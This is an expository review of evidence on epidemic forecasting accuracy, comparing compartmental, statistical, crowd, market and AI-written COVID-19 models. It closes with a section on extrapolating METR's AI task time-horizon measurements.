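| 14 | – | +16% | +8% | −14% |

One week ahead, every class of model did worse on average than the constant forecast. Curve fitters and ensembles had much lower error at that horizon than compartmental models that did not reset their states. By four weeks ahead, the curve fitters had lost that advantage and the ensembles kept only a small one. From five weeks ahead, the compartmental models without state resetting had lower error than both. Compartmental models with state resetting had the lowest error of any class at every horizon.

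Resetting improved forecasts more than having a mechanism did. Compartmental models without resetting had 3% less error than curve-fitting models at six weeks, 15% less at ten and 7% less at fourteen. Models with resetting outperformed those without it by roughly 10% to 20% at almost every forecast horizon. Rahmandad and colleagues suggest that the equations of contagion rule out many implausible futures, while a flexible curve can fit past data closely and then forecast badly.

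Factors other than model structure could explain these associations. Only about half a dozen models reset their states, and Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated teams may simply be more likely to use resetting. Their regressions also didn't adjust for differences in skill between individual models, and an apparent difference in the European data faded after that adjustment. Once they had accounted for the difficulty of each target, a model's class explained 2% or less of the remaining variation in error. They classified each model by its most recent method, so they counted the early curve-fitted forecasts from the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) as mechanistic because the group later switched to a compartmental model.

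The set of competing models also changed. The regression has 80,676 observations for forecasts four weeks ahead, 38,180 for five weeks and 8,931 for fourteen. This change cannot explain why the compartmental models caught up with the curve fitters, because they did so within the first four weeks of the forecast horizon, which most teams still covered. Their lead at longer horizons may partly reflect which teams kept forecasting that far ahead.

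*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* reports that model classes in Europe hardly differed at one to four weeks. Most of the American table agrees, with curve fitters and ordinary compartmental models within about 2% of each other at three and four weeks. The exception was the models with resetting, which were already 16% better than the constant forecast at four weeks. The European study had no separate class for these models, so its averages could not have shown such a lead.

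Two further checks in the supplement agree with the main result. When Rahmandad and colleagues scored the 95% prediction intervals, which they had left out of their main analysis, the models with resetting had a larger lead. They also compared forecasts that crossed a peak or trough with forecasts made and resolved within one phase. All classes of model did worse across turning points. The advantage of ordinary compartmental models over curve fitters grew faster with the forecast horizon across turning points than within a phase, though they call this evidence indicative at best.

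### A transmission rate that responds to deaths

Most compartmental teams assumed the reproduction number would stay at their latest estimate, but the best long-range models did not. One of them, YYG, let the reproduction number move towards an equilibrium of about 1 after a state reopened. IHME's model assumed that a state would impose distancing measures once its projected deaths passed eight per million people a day.

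*Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* (2024) distinguishes two ways of handling behaviour. Modellers can feed it in from outside, for example as mobility data or an assumed reopening date, or make it a feedback that depends on the state of the epidemic inside the model. IHME used the second way, but few others did. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* (2023) counts only one model of COVID-19 deaths that explicitly assumes policy changes as the epidemic worsens. The omission is odd, since, as *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (2026) notes, communities already closed schools, banned gatherings and wore masks in the 1918 influenza pandemic.

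For their second study, Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb, a model with four states (susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed) and a behavioural feedback, which the "b" stands for. Its transmission rate is

$$\beta = \beta_0 \, w \, \frac{1}{(1 + \alpha f')^{\gamma}}$$

Here β₀ is the transmission rate when nobody is worried, w is the effect of the weather, and f′ is the perceived risk of death. The parameters α and γ set how strongly people respond to that risk (γ is an exponent here, not the recovery rate of the SIR model). Perceived risk follows the actual death rate f with a delay:

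$$\frac{df'}{dt} = \frac{f - f'}{\tau}, \qquad \tau = \begin{cases} \tau_U & \text{if } f > f' \\ \tau_D & \text{if } f \le f' \end{cases}$$

The two delays let people take fright at one speed and relax at another.

Take a hypothetical population in which each case infects three others when nobody is worried and almost everyone is still susceptible. Measure deaths per million people a day, set α to 0.5 and γ to 1, and ignore the weather. When people perceive one death per million a day, transmission falls to two-thirds of its worry-free rate. The reproduction number is 2, so the epidemic grows. At a perceived ten deaths, transmission falls to a sixth, the reproduction number is 0.5, and the epidemic shrinks. At four deaths the reproduction number is exactly 1. In general, the balance comes where

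$$f' = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\left(R_0\, w\, \frac{S}{N}\right)^{1/\gamma} - 1\right]$$

with R₀ the reproduction number in a worry-free, fully susceptible population and S/N the share still susceptible. Without any feedback, the SIR epidemic with R₀ = 3 described earlier would cause about 150 deaths per million a day at its peak, assuming that 0.5% of infected people die. With the feedback, deaths move around four.

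The death rate does not settle at the balance immediately, because deaths lag infections by weeks and people become afraid only after deaths rise. By the time they react, more people who will die are already infected, so the death rate overshoots. People then cut their contacts sharply, infections fall, the death rate drops below the balance, and people relax. The model can therefore produce several waves even without the effects of weather or holidays.

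SEIRb leaves out nearly everything else: vaccination, variants, age, hospital care, travel and mobility data. Rahmandad and colleagues estimated nine parameters separately for each of 53 states and territories and each weekly forecast date, using only the reported cases and deaths up to that date. They reset the states once, just before projecting. For infectious people the formula is

$$I^* = \frac{x_d\,(1 + s_I)}{i}\,\tau_2$$

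where x_d is the recent number of deaths a day, i is the infection fatality rate, τ₂ is the time spent infectious, and s_I corrects for the recent trend in cases and deaths. If ten people die each day and the fatality rate is 0.5%, about 2,000 people must be leaving the infectious state daily. With an infectious period of ten days, about 20,000 people are infectious. If deaths are rising, today's figure must be higher than that, and s_I raises it.

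### Removing one feature at a time

Rahmandad and colleagues ran their model, and three versions that each lacked one feature, for 46 weekly dates from May 2020 to March 2021. This gave 46,116 forecasts per version to compare with the recorded deaths. Their benchmark was a median ensemble of their model and the hub's 61 models.

The full model beat this ensemble. Without the behavioural feedback, it fell well behind both the ensemble and most of the hub's individual models. Removing state resetting made the forecasts worse for the first eight weeks and made little difference afterwards. The weather effect mattered more at longer forecast horizons. Beyond five weeks, SEIRb ranked second among all the models, behind either IHME's or YYG's. At shorter horizons it ranked in the top ten, and MechBayes was among the leaders.

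It makes sense that state resetting would stop helping after eight weeks, because a better starting point matters less further into the forecast. But in the first study, the models that reset their states still did about 20% better than other compartmental models at fourteen weeks. If the eight-week limit is right, something else about those teams must explain most of their long-range lead, perhaps how they projected behaviour.

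Removing the feedback from SEIRb was a weak test of it, because the transmission rate then varies only with the weather, and no such model could reproduce a year in which Americans shut down, reopened and shut down again. A fairer comparison would have been with a version whose transmission rate drifts, as in MechBayes. The test shows that a long-range model must let behaviour change somehow. The better evidence that behaviour should respond to deaths inside the model is that SEIRb and IHME's model, which both had this feedback, outranked nearly all the others at long range.

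Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb after the events, and acknowledge that it probably also benefited from knowledge nobody had in 2020. The weather index had been public since May 2020, but they raised it to the power of 2.64 based on modelling published in 2021. When they fitted the model to an earlier date, the starting points for the parameter search also included the values found for the following week. The versions with features removed shared most of these advantages, so the comparisons between them are more reliable than SEIRb's ranking against teams that forecast in real time.

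All the data come from one year of one pandemic. The states went through its waves at similar times, so a model that predicted the autumn 2020 peak scored well in many states at once, perhaps by luck. The study also ends before vaccination and the Delta variant changed the link between infections and deaths, on which the feedback depends.

*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* compared seven models that covered many countries. For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error in global deaths rose from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at twelve. The two most accurate models at twelve weeks were SIKJalpha, at 23.7%, and IHME's, at 24.6%. Eight weeks ahead, the models missed the date of peak deaths by an average of 29 days, so even fairly accurate forecasts of total deaths were a poor guide to when hospitals would be busiest.

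### Why "no change" was hard to beat

The constant forecast, which predicts that deaths will stay at this week's level, beat many of the hub's models at both short and long range. Rahmandad and colleagues attribute this to behavioural feedback. When the reproduction number is well above 1, deaths climb until people respond and push it down. When it is well below 1, the danger recedes, people meet more, and the reproduction number rises again. It therefore tends to settle near 1, where each case leads to about one more and deaths stay level if the fatality rate holds steady. The constant forecast makes the same prediction without modelling behaviour.

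This also explains why some simple forecasts fail. An exponential curve assumes that the present growth rate will last, but the feedback tends to change that rate. A compartmental model that holds the reproduction number at 1.5 for three months makes the same mistake. Predicting that the number will stay the same is as simple as predicting that the growth rate will, but the two forecasts can therefore differ greatly in accuracy over a long range.

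The best models still beat the constant forecast at every range up to twenty weeks, but their advantage stopped growing after about twelve. Rahmandad and colleagues take this as a sign that long-range forecasts can add only so much to that simple rule. The feedback also doesn't fully explain the waves. Reich and Ray, who directed the US forecast hub, observed in *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response* (2022) that some rapid declines, such as those in many parts of the United States in January 2021 and January 2022, had no clear explanation even in hindsight.

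### Projections under stated conditions

A forecaster looking months ahead must also deal with events that no epidemic model generates, such as a new variant or the approval of a vaccine. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub handled these by specifying them in advance. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it ran sixteen rounds of projections, each covering 12 to 52 weeks. It published all but two, a practice round and one that the Omicron variant made obsolete before release. In nearly every round the organisers chose two uncertainties, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a variant, and set a high and a low value for each, which gave four scenarios. Between four and nine teams then made projections for all four. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes a later round, in June 2023, that looked two years ahead.

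In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) had to separate errors that arose because a scenario did not happen from errors that arose because the models were wrong about what would follow from it. Where they could check a scenario's assumptions against later data, the real value fell between the high and low settings for 14 of 19 uncertainties. But in half of the public rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Howerton and colleagues excluded the weeks after that point and scored the scenarios closest to what had happened.

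The combined projection then did better than a forecast of no change, with a weighted interval score 46% lower for cases, 39% lower for hospital admissions and 58% lower for deaths. It also consistently beat the only statistical trend model in the evaluation, a smooth curve fitted to the past year of data and extended. Nearly all the teams used mechanistic models, thirteen in total, most of them compartmental. The evaluation is limited evidence about how the two methods compare, because it tested curve fitting with a single, automatically fitted curve.

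In most rounds, recent data improved accuracy more than knowledge of the scenario did. Howerton and colleagues compared the projections with forecasts that the US forecast hub made four weeks before each date. The projections, often made months earlier, scored 48% worse on cases, 41% worse on hospital admissions and about twice as badly on deaths. They were also overconfident. The 95% intervals of the combined projections contained the outcome about 79% of the time, and those of the median individual model did so about 40% of the time.

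The projections were weakest at anticipating a new rise. They correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat in 43% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing and 34% for assuming the current trend would continue. They predicted only 24% of the actual increases.

The Delta and Omicron rounds show how much the projections depend on which conditions the scenarios fix. The mid-2021 projections assumed the right transmissibility for Delta but missed the timing and size of its wave. Howerton and colleagues think this happened because vaccine protection waned faster than expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer. For the first Omicron wave, the scenarios included early data from South Africa, and behaviour stayed fairly stable. Those projections followed the wave closely for three months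 and beat the four-week forecasts for cases and hospital admissions, but Howerton and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the projections did so well.

Choosing which scenarios to score after the event favours the projections, because a forecaster gets only one attempt. The scenario closest to what happened should have scored best, but it did so in only 57% of comparisons, so some projections were accurate for the wrong reasons.

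### Bias in the Austin forecasts

*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest criticism of compartmental forecasts, but it examines only one model. The University of Texas COVID-19 Modeling Consortium used that model to forecast hospital demand in the Austin area, and the city used the forecasts to help decide on restrictions and extra hospital capacity. The model had separate age and risk groups and a transmission rate that depended on mobile-phone location data. The paper compares the model's forecasts from 246 dates with what happened up to 20 days later.

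The model predicted too many patients, especially during surges. Twenty days ahead, it forecast on average 43 too many hospital patients when numbers were falling and 169 too many when they were rising. For intensive care the figures were 15 and 74, in an area with an estimated 200 intensive-care beds for COVID-19 patients. Its forecasts of deaths were much less biased.

A modeller could have corrected part of this error in real time by checking whether numbers had been rising over the previous two weeks. The gain would have been modest, because the direction of the trend accounted for 12% of the variation in the 20-day errors for hospital patients and 18% for intensive care.

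Sudhakar and colleagues examined one model in one city, less than three weeks ahead, and did not compare it with a statistical model. Their data cannot support their conclusion that the findings apply to every compartmental model based on differential equations. They attribute the bias to the assumptions that everybody mixes equally, that nobody enters or leaves the population, and that infections take a simple course, but they did not test whether changing any of these would have removed it.

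The modellers had made that comparison themselves in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022), which tested their model against two statistical ones, an ARIMA model and a random walk. A random walk predicts that the next value will equal the last one plus noise. The central forecasts of all three had about the same typical error. The statistical models were very accurate while numbers were stable but failed to predict rapid growth or decline, and the mechanistic model was more accurate and precise during surges. Its 95% intervals contained the number of hospital patients 93% of the time one week ahead and 88% of the time three weeks ahead. Although Fox and colleagues were evaluating their own model in retrospect, they too reported that it overpredicted demand, especially at peaks.

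Missing behavioural feedback would explain some of this bias. If people become more careful as hospitals fill, a model that projects the current rate of spread will predict too many patients in a surge. It should also predict too few while numbers are falling, because people relax, but the Austin forecasts were too high then as well. They were already about 20 hospital patients too high one day ahead, before any change in behaviour could have mattered, so some of the error came from the projections' starting values.

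## Controlled comparisons of epidemic models on the same data

Fox and colleagues compared their Austin model with an ARIMA model and a random walk by running all three on the same hospital data, so differences between teams could not explain the results. Other researchers have used this design with more models, more places or simulated epidemics. Most of their comparisons are backtests, which lack the real-time conditions of a forecast hub.

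### Renewal models against time-series models

Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, tested two mechanistic and three statistical models on daily cases in six large US states. Both mechanistic models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, use the renewal equation:

$$E[I_t] = R_t \sum_{j} w_j\, I_{t-j}$$

Here I_t is the number of new infections on day t and R_t is the reproduction number. The weight w_j is the share of a person's onward infections that happen j days after that person caught the disease. Suppose people pass on 20% of their infections after one day, 50% after two and 30% after three, and that 100, 120 and 150 people caught the disease on the last three days. The weighted sum is 0.2 × 150 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 120. If the reproduction number is 1.5, the model predicts 180 infections today and about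 220 tomorrow. If it stays at 1.5, growth settles at about 22% a day.

EpiEstim estimates the reproduction number from the latest week of data and carries it forward. The weights then have little effect on the forecast, because the modeller uses them first to turn recent growth into a reproduction number and then to turn that number back into growth.

The statistical models all used the logarithm of cases. SARIMA is an ARIMA model with a weekly cycle. Prophet fits a straight-line trend whose slope can change at dates it estimates from the data. The Gaussian process treats counts on nearby days as correlated and adds together a slow trend, short-term variation and a weekly pattern. Every Sunday for a year from March 2020, Banholzer and colleagues refitted each model to the previous two months of data and forecast the next two weeks. They scored the forecasts on a log scale with the continuous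 ranked probability score, which is closely related to the WIS.

The Gaussian process had the best score at one and two weeks ahead and in all six states, though its lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim was not statistically significant at two weeks. Prophet, another statistical model, came last, behind SARIMA and the two mechanistic models. The Gaussian process did particularly well while cases were falling, because its forecasts turned downward sooner. The statistical models were also better at warning of "hotspots", weeks in which cases rose by at least a quarter, and Prophet gave the best warnings despite its poor overall score.

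Banholzer and colleagues used case counts that included later official corrections, and for each model they reported the version that scored best over the test year, though the versions differed little. The larger limitation is the two-week forecast horizon, which, as in the earlier SIR example, is too short for depletion of the susceptible population to have much effect. The renewal equation did not improve short-term case forecasts in this test, but the test did not measure what a mechanism contributes when growth is about to change.

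### Simulated outbreaks

Six American states that went through the same waves are not six independent tests. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, avoided this problem by simulating 324 outbreaks with Covasim, a program that follows individual people as they meet and infect one another. They halved, kept or doubled each of four properties of the disease, such as the share of symptomatic cases that become severe, and ran each of the 81 resulting diseases under four patterns of mobility: constant, seasonal, abrupt lockdowns, and the pattern recorded in one Swedish region during the pandemic.

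They fitted 14 models to each outbreak: seven compartmental models, two exponential curves, and five models that predict from recent values, including the baseline, an average of the past seven days. Every 20 days they forecast the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days ahead, leaving out dates with fewer than ten patients. They then ran the same models on real hospital data from 2020 for Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States.

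The table gives the average percentage error for some of the models, excluding each model's worst 5% of forecasts. VAR (vector autoregression) predicts hospital patients, new infections and mobility together from their recent values. The SIRH models add a hospital state to the SIR model and differ in which recovery rates the modeller fixes in advance. SEIR-Mob is a compartmental model whose transmission rate follows mobility.

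| Model | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | Real, 7 days | Real, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day average (baseline) | 55% | 100% | 26% | 38% |
| Exponential curve | 17% | 39% | 22% | 49% |
| ARIMA | 32% | 135% | 22% | 48% |
| VAR | 31% | 110% | 22% | 44% |
| SIRH2 | 37% | 57% | 18% | 31% |
| SIRH3 | 24% | 47% | 25% | 53% |
| SEIR-Mob | 21% | 41% | 21% | 44% |

No type of model was consistently best. On the simulated outbreaks, the exponential curve had the lowest percentage error, but VAR had the best average rank on the WIS. VAR was often close but sometimes very far off, and ranks don't reflect the size of a miss. The exponential curve's central forecasts were good, but some of its intervals were extremely wide, which the WIS penalises.

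The stage of the epidemic mattered more than the type of model. VAR ranked near the top when each case was infecting more than 1.2 others, but six models outranked it when transmission was low. SEIR-Mob was the best model when transmission had almost stopped, but seven others beat it during rapid growth. The University of Melbourne's compartmental model showed the same pattern in Victoria. Melikechi and colleagues found that growth-phase data constrain a compartmental model's parameters poorly, which is a likely reason for this pattern.

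As the forecast horizon lengthened from 7 to 14 days, the autoregressive models fell in the rankings, while the compartmental models held steady or rose. US death forecasts showed a similar shift over longer horizons.

However, the simulated test favoured the compartmental models in several ways. The SIRH models started with the true population of one million, all of it susceptible except for one infected person. Covasim makes transmission depend on mobility, and so do three of the compartmental models. The mobility patterns were fixed in advance, so simulated people did not become more careful as hospitals filled up. But extra knowledge of the disease did not help much, since fixing both recovery rates at their true values gave about the same accuracy as estimating them.

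On the real data, most of the differences disappeared. At 14 days, only one of the 13 other models, SIRH2, had a lower percentage error than the baseline, a seven-day average. VAR fell to the middle of the rankings, and the exponential curve, the most accurate model in simulation, did worse than the baseline. Three of the seven compartmental models still rose in the WIS ranking between 7 and 14 days, but three fell. The median of all 14 models was more accurate than any single model, with errors of 14% at 7 days and 27% at 14 days. An ensemble whose weights Béchade and colleagues had tuned on the simulated outbreaks ranked first on those outbreaks but was less accurate than the median on real data.

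### Adding compartments and epidemic equations

*Systematic Comparison of Different Compartmental Models for Predicting COVID-19 Progression* (2025) tests whether a more detailed mechanism forecasts better by comparing four models on US infections: SIR, with three states; SEIRD, which adds exposed and dead people; SEAIRD, which also separates people without symptoms; and a six-state version of SIDARTHE, which distinguishes asymptomatic, symptomatic and severe infections. Each model forecast 120 days ahead from five dates between March 2020 and November 2021.

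Adding states to the models did not reliably improve their predictions. In the period starting in March 2020, SEAIRD predicted a peak of about two million infections, far too many, while the other three models predicted too few. In the next three periods, SEAIRD and SIDARTHE had smaller errors than SIR and SEIRD, which predicted too many infections. In the winter of Delta and Omicron, the three-state SIR model came closest to the peak.

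The comparison confounds the number of states with how the researchers set the parameters. They fitted SEAIRD to data but gave the other models fixed values with a basic reproduction number between 1.2 and 1.6. The appendix lists a single transmission rate for SIR, so SIR may have succeeded in one winter only because that rate happened to suit the wave. SEAIRD followed the Omicron wave closely when refitted every five days but fell far short when fitted once. However, the refitted version forecast at most a few days past its latest data, while the other forecast up to 120 days, so much of the gain probably comes from the shorter horizon.

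In a cleaner test, *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) trained the same neural networks with and without an auxiliary model built from epidemic equations. The auxiliary model's own forecast errors also counted in training. Each network forecast many regions together. The tests covered eleven datasets, mostly of COVID-19, and forecasts from one day to one month ahead. They retrained every network from scratch as new data arrived, using only the latest 100 observations.

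Adding SIR-type equations helped only some networks on some datasets, where it often cut the error by 5% to 15%. Adding calendar information, or dropping zeros and outliers from the training data, could cut the error by more than 20%. None of these changes worked everywhere, and making one without checking made a network worse more often than better. Lyu and colleagues picked the best combination for each network and dataset, which lowered the error by 9% on average, but most methods still did worse than a forecast that repeated the last observed value. They did worse even during outbreaks, when that simple forecast should do badly, because every method predicted too few cases. The test covers only point forecasts. It may also understate what these networks could do with longer records, because 100 observations is very little data for a neural network.

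### Human forecasters and prediction markets

A person forecasting without a model can use information that no equation in a model represents, such as a lockdown announced that morning. Bosse and colleagues tested this in real time from October 2020 to March 2021. They submitted forecasts from their renewal model to the German and Polish hub, along with a crowd forecast that averaged predictions people entered on a website. For deaths, they added a convolution model, which predicts deaths as a fraction of reported cases, spread over the usual delay between report and death. They compared these forecasts with an ensemble of the hub's other models.

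| Forecast, two weeks ahead | Relative WIS, cases | Relative WIS, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | – | 1.22 |

The crowd of human forecasters beat the ensemble on cases but lost to it on deaths. All the forecasts missed the November peak in Germany, and the renewal model overshot the most because it kept projecting exponential growth. The crowd adapted fastest, perhaps because its members knew Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its testing criteria on 11 November. The crowd may have done worse on deaths because people find it hard to judge by eye how many will follow from reported cases.

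The two death models are particularly clear to compare because the same team built them with the same software. The convolution model, which used cases, had an error about a third lower than the renewal model, which estimated its reproduction number from deaths alone. This advantage shrank at three and four weeks ahead, when the convolution model had to rely increasingly on forecast cases.

A typical crowd forecast combined only six people's predictions. Most participants dropped out after one submission, and the only two who took part every week were study authors. The crowd was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals for cases contained the outcome 55% of the time two weeks ahead and only 38% four weeks ahead. As an ensemble, the crowd forecast also had an advantage over any single model.

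Prediction markets also combine human judgement. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the prices imply probabilities. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, examined 16 markets on US influenza hospitalisations on the trading site Polymarket. The markets ranked in the bottom quarter of the models submitted to FluSight, and the FluSight ensemble beat them on every score. The best mixture of the two gave the markets no weight on two of three scores and 18% on the third, for a gain of less than 1%. In monthly markets on measles cases, an ARIMA model that used only past counts beat the markets in every month.

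Traders also gave some probability to impossible outcomes. In the first influenza market, they put nearly 8% on a cumulative total lower than the one already reported. Weekly trading was only $15,000 to $25,000, so traders could earn little by correcting such errors. The evidence covers one site, two diseases and less than a year of influenza markets. Dudley and Magdaleno averaged each market's score over the whole time it was open and argue that this favours the markets, since later prices reflect newer data. But the average also includes early prices, which may reflect less data than the FluSight teams had, so the net effect is unclear.

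### Neural networks trained on simulations

Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025), in *Mantis*, combined the two approaches differently. They trained a neural network on more than 400 million days of simulated outbreaks and no real data. Mechanistic models with different routes of transmission, seasons, interventions and reporting errors generated the simulations. The network takes a series of past counts and continues it by pattern recognition, without being fitted to the disease.

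On state-level COVID-19 deaths from the early pandemic, Mantis had a relative WIS of 0.63, the same as MechBayes and slightly worse than the hub ensemble's 0.61. Its central forecasts had marginally the lowest error, at 0.65 against 0.66 for the ensemble. SARIMA had a relative WIS of 1.10, worse than the no-change baseline. Mantis also ranked first or second on both measures for every other disease tested. These included hepatitis B, in which people can stay infectious for years, although no simulated disease had an average infectious period longer than ten days. Dudley and colleagues caution that hepatitis B counts are so stable that there was little to predict.

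The COVID-19 result compares Mantis's retrospective forecasts with forecasts that teams made in real time. The network saw no COVID-19 data in training, but Dudley and colleagues built their simulator after the pandemic, when the effects of interventions and reporting delays were already known. They also report that Mantis had a lower relative error at eight weeks than any hub model at four. That comparison favors Mantis, because a no-change forecast is easier to beat at longer range. Long forecasts could also get the timing badly wrong. In one Brazilian state, Mantis predicted the height of the 2004 dengue peak well but placed it 18 weeks too early. According to *Reservoir* (2026), which describes the simulated dataset behind Mantis, public health agencies in several countries now use the model.

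### Forecasting models written by AI

AI systems can now write forecasting models, so one programmer can in effect build many kinds. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, tested a Google system called ERA on the US COVID-19 hub's 2024–25 season. In ERA, a language model writes and repeatedly rewrites forecasting code, and a search procedure chooses which versions to develop further. For each forecasting period, ERA selected a model using the previous six weeks, then forecast hospital admissions in 52 states and territories. Its average WIS was 26, against 29 for the hub ensemble. This was also a backtest, using data as of 1 May 2025, which may have included corrections unavailable to the hub's teams.

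Aygün and colleagues also had ERA rebuild eight models that teams had submitted, working from their short public descriptions. Six of the rebuilt models scored better than the originals, and the other two lacked outside data that the original teams had used. The six followed the same descriptions as the originals, so their better scores came from the code and the fitting. This supports the hub finding that models of the same type vary widely in accuracy.

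ERA then combined pairs of these models into 26 hybrids, 11 of which beat both of the models they combined. Fourteen of its models beat the hub ensemble, and ten of those were hybrids. One successful hybrid joined a renewal model to an autoregression. But the two most common components, a seasonal average of past years and an autoregression on recent weeks, were statistical. The count of 14 comes from only three weekly forecast dates, too few to include many turning points.

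Lyu and colleagues gave a similar AI agent a harder task, building a model that used the geography of an epidemic. They tuned the model on influenza data and tested it on all 11 of their datasets. After 24 hours, the agent's model beat the last-value forecast on six of them. The agent had tried more than 250 ways of using information from neighbouring regions, but removing all the spatial features made little difference and often improved the forecasts.

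## AI forecasts that extrapolate measured performance

Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress must first choose what to measure, because nobody publishes an official count of AI capability like the case and death counts that health agencies publish for epidemics. Most benchmark scores make a poor series because they stop at 100%, and researchers then move to a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. METR's task time horizon is measured in human working time, which has no upper limit, so a single series can run from the weakest models to the strongest. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

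### From timed experts to a trend line

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* adds that METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.

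Next, the AI attempts every task several times, using software that lets it run code and other tools, and an automatic scorer records each attempt as a pass or a fail. How long the AI takes does not count. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The curve has two parameters, which METR estimates separately for each AI. At t = h the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50% task time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Inverting the formula gives the task length for any other success rate p:

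$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Under this curve, a hypothetical AI with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 would have an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance on a 12-hour task and a 33% chance on a 40-hour task. Its 80% task time horizon would be 1.2 hours, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's task time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm:

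$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{\text{release date}}{d}$$

Because log₂ h rises by one every d days, d is the doubling time of h. This last regression is the forecast, and the earlier steps only produce the points it is fitted to.

Measuring tasks by the time humans take makes sense only if that time predicts where AI systems fail, and METR found that it did. A 2025 METR post with the same title as the paper suggests that this is because AI agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills each step needs. But human time predicts success on any single task only loosely. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a task time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's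 human experts also came to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project might do the same work much faster.

### Doubling times and what they imply

In the 2025 paper, the task time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

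METR revised the measurement in January 2026. It enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. It re-measured 14 of the 33 earlier models and kept the old values for the oldest ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed almost the same, at 196.5 days. For models released since 2023, changing the set of tasks cut the doubling time by a fifth, from 165.3 days to 130.8, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. Most of that change came from lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

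*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was the next update, published on 20 November 2026. Its main results, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the task time horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

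A small difference in doubling time makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose the current task time horizon is 12 hours and we want to know when it will reach a working month, about 167 hours. That takes 3.8 doublings, so if the doubling time is constant, each month added to it delays the forecast date by 3.8 months.

| Trend used | Doubling time | Time from 12 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
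| Models since 2019, January 2026 revision | 196.5 days | 25 months |
| Models since 2023, January 2026 revision | 130.8 days | 16 months |
| Models since 2024, January 2026 revision | 88.6 days | 11 months |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 14 months |

The starting point matters just as much. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 130.8 days, the time horizon would reach a working month in 21 months if it started at 5.3 hours and in six months if it started at 66.

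### Why forecasters trust the line

The main argument for extrapolation is that it requires few assumptions. The forecaster needs to know the trend's current level and slope, and to assume that the slope will last. An input model needs several uncertain estimates, and published figures for algorithmic progress alone differ by a factor of twenty. Measured performance already reflects the combined effect of every input, including techniques that developers keep secret.

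A trend can also outlast the explanations people give for it. The task time horizon doubled more than fourteen times in the seven years between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, while developers changed how they built models and what they spent their compute on. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reported that growth had reached about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks) took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. METR reported the same pace in November, equivalent to a doubling every 3.6 months. The slowdown may still come in 2027, but a forecaster who had cut the growth rate for 2026 for that reason would have been wrong.

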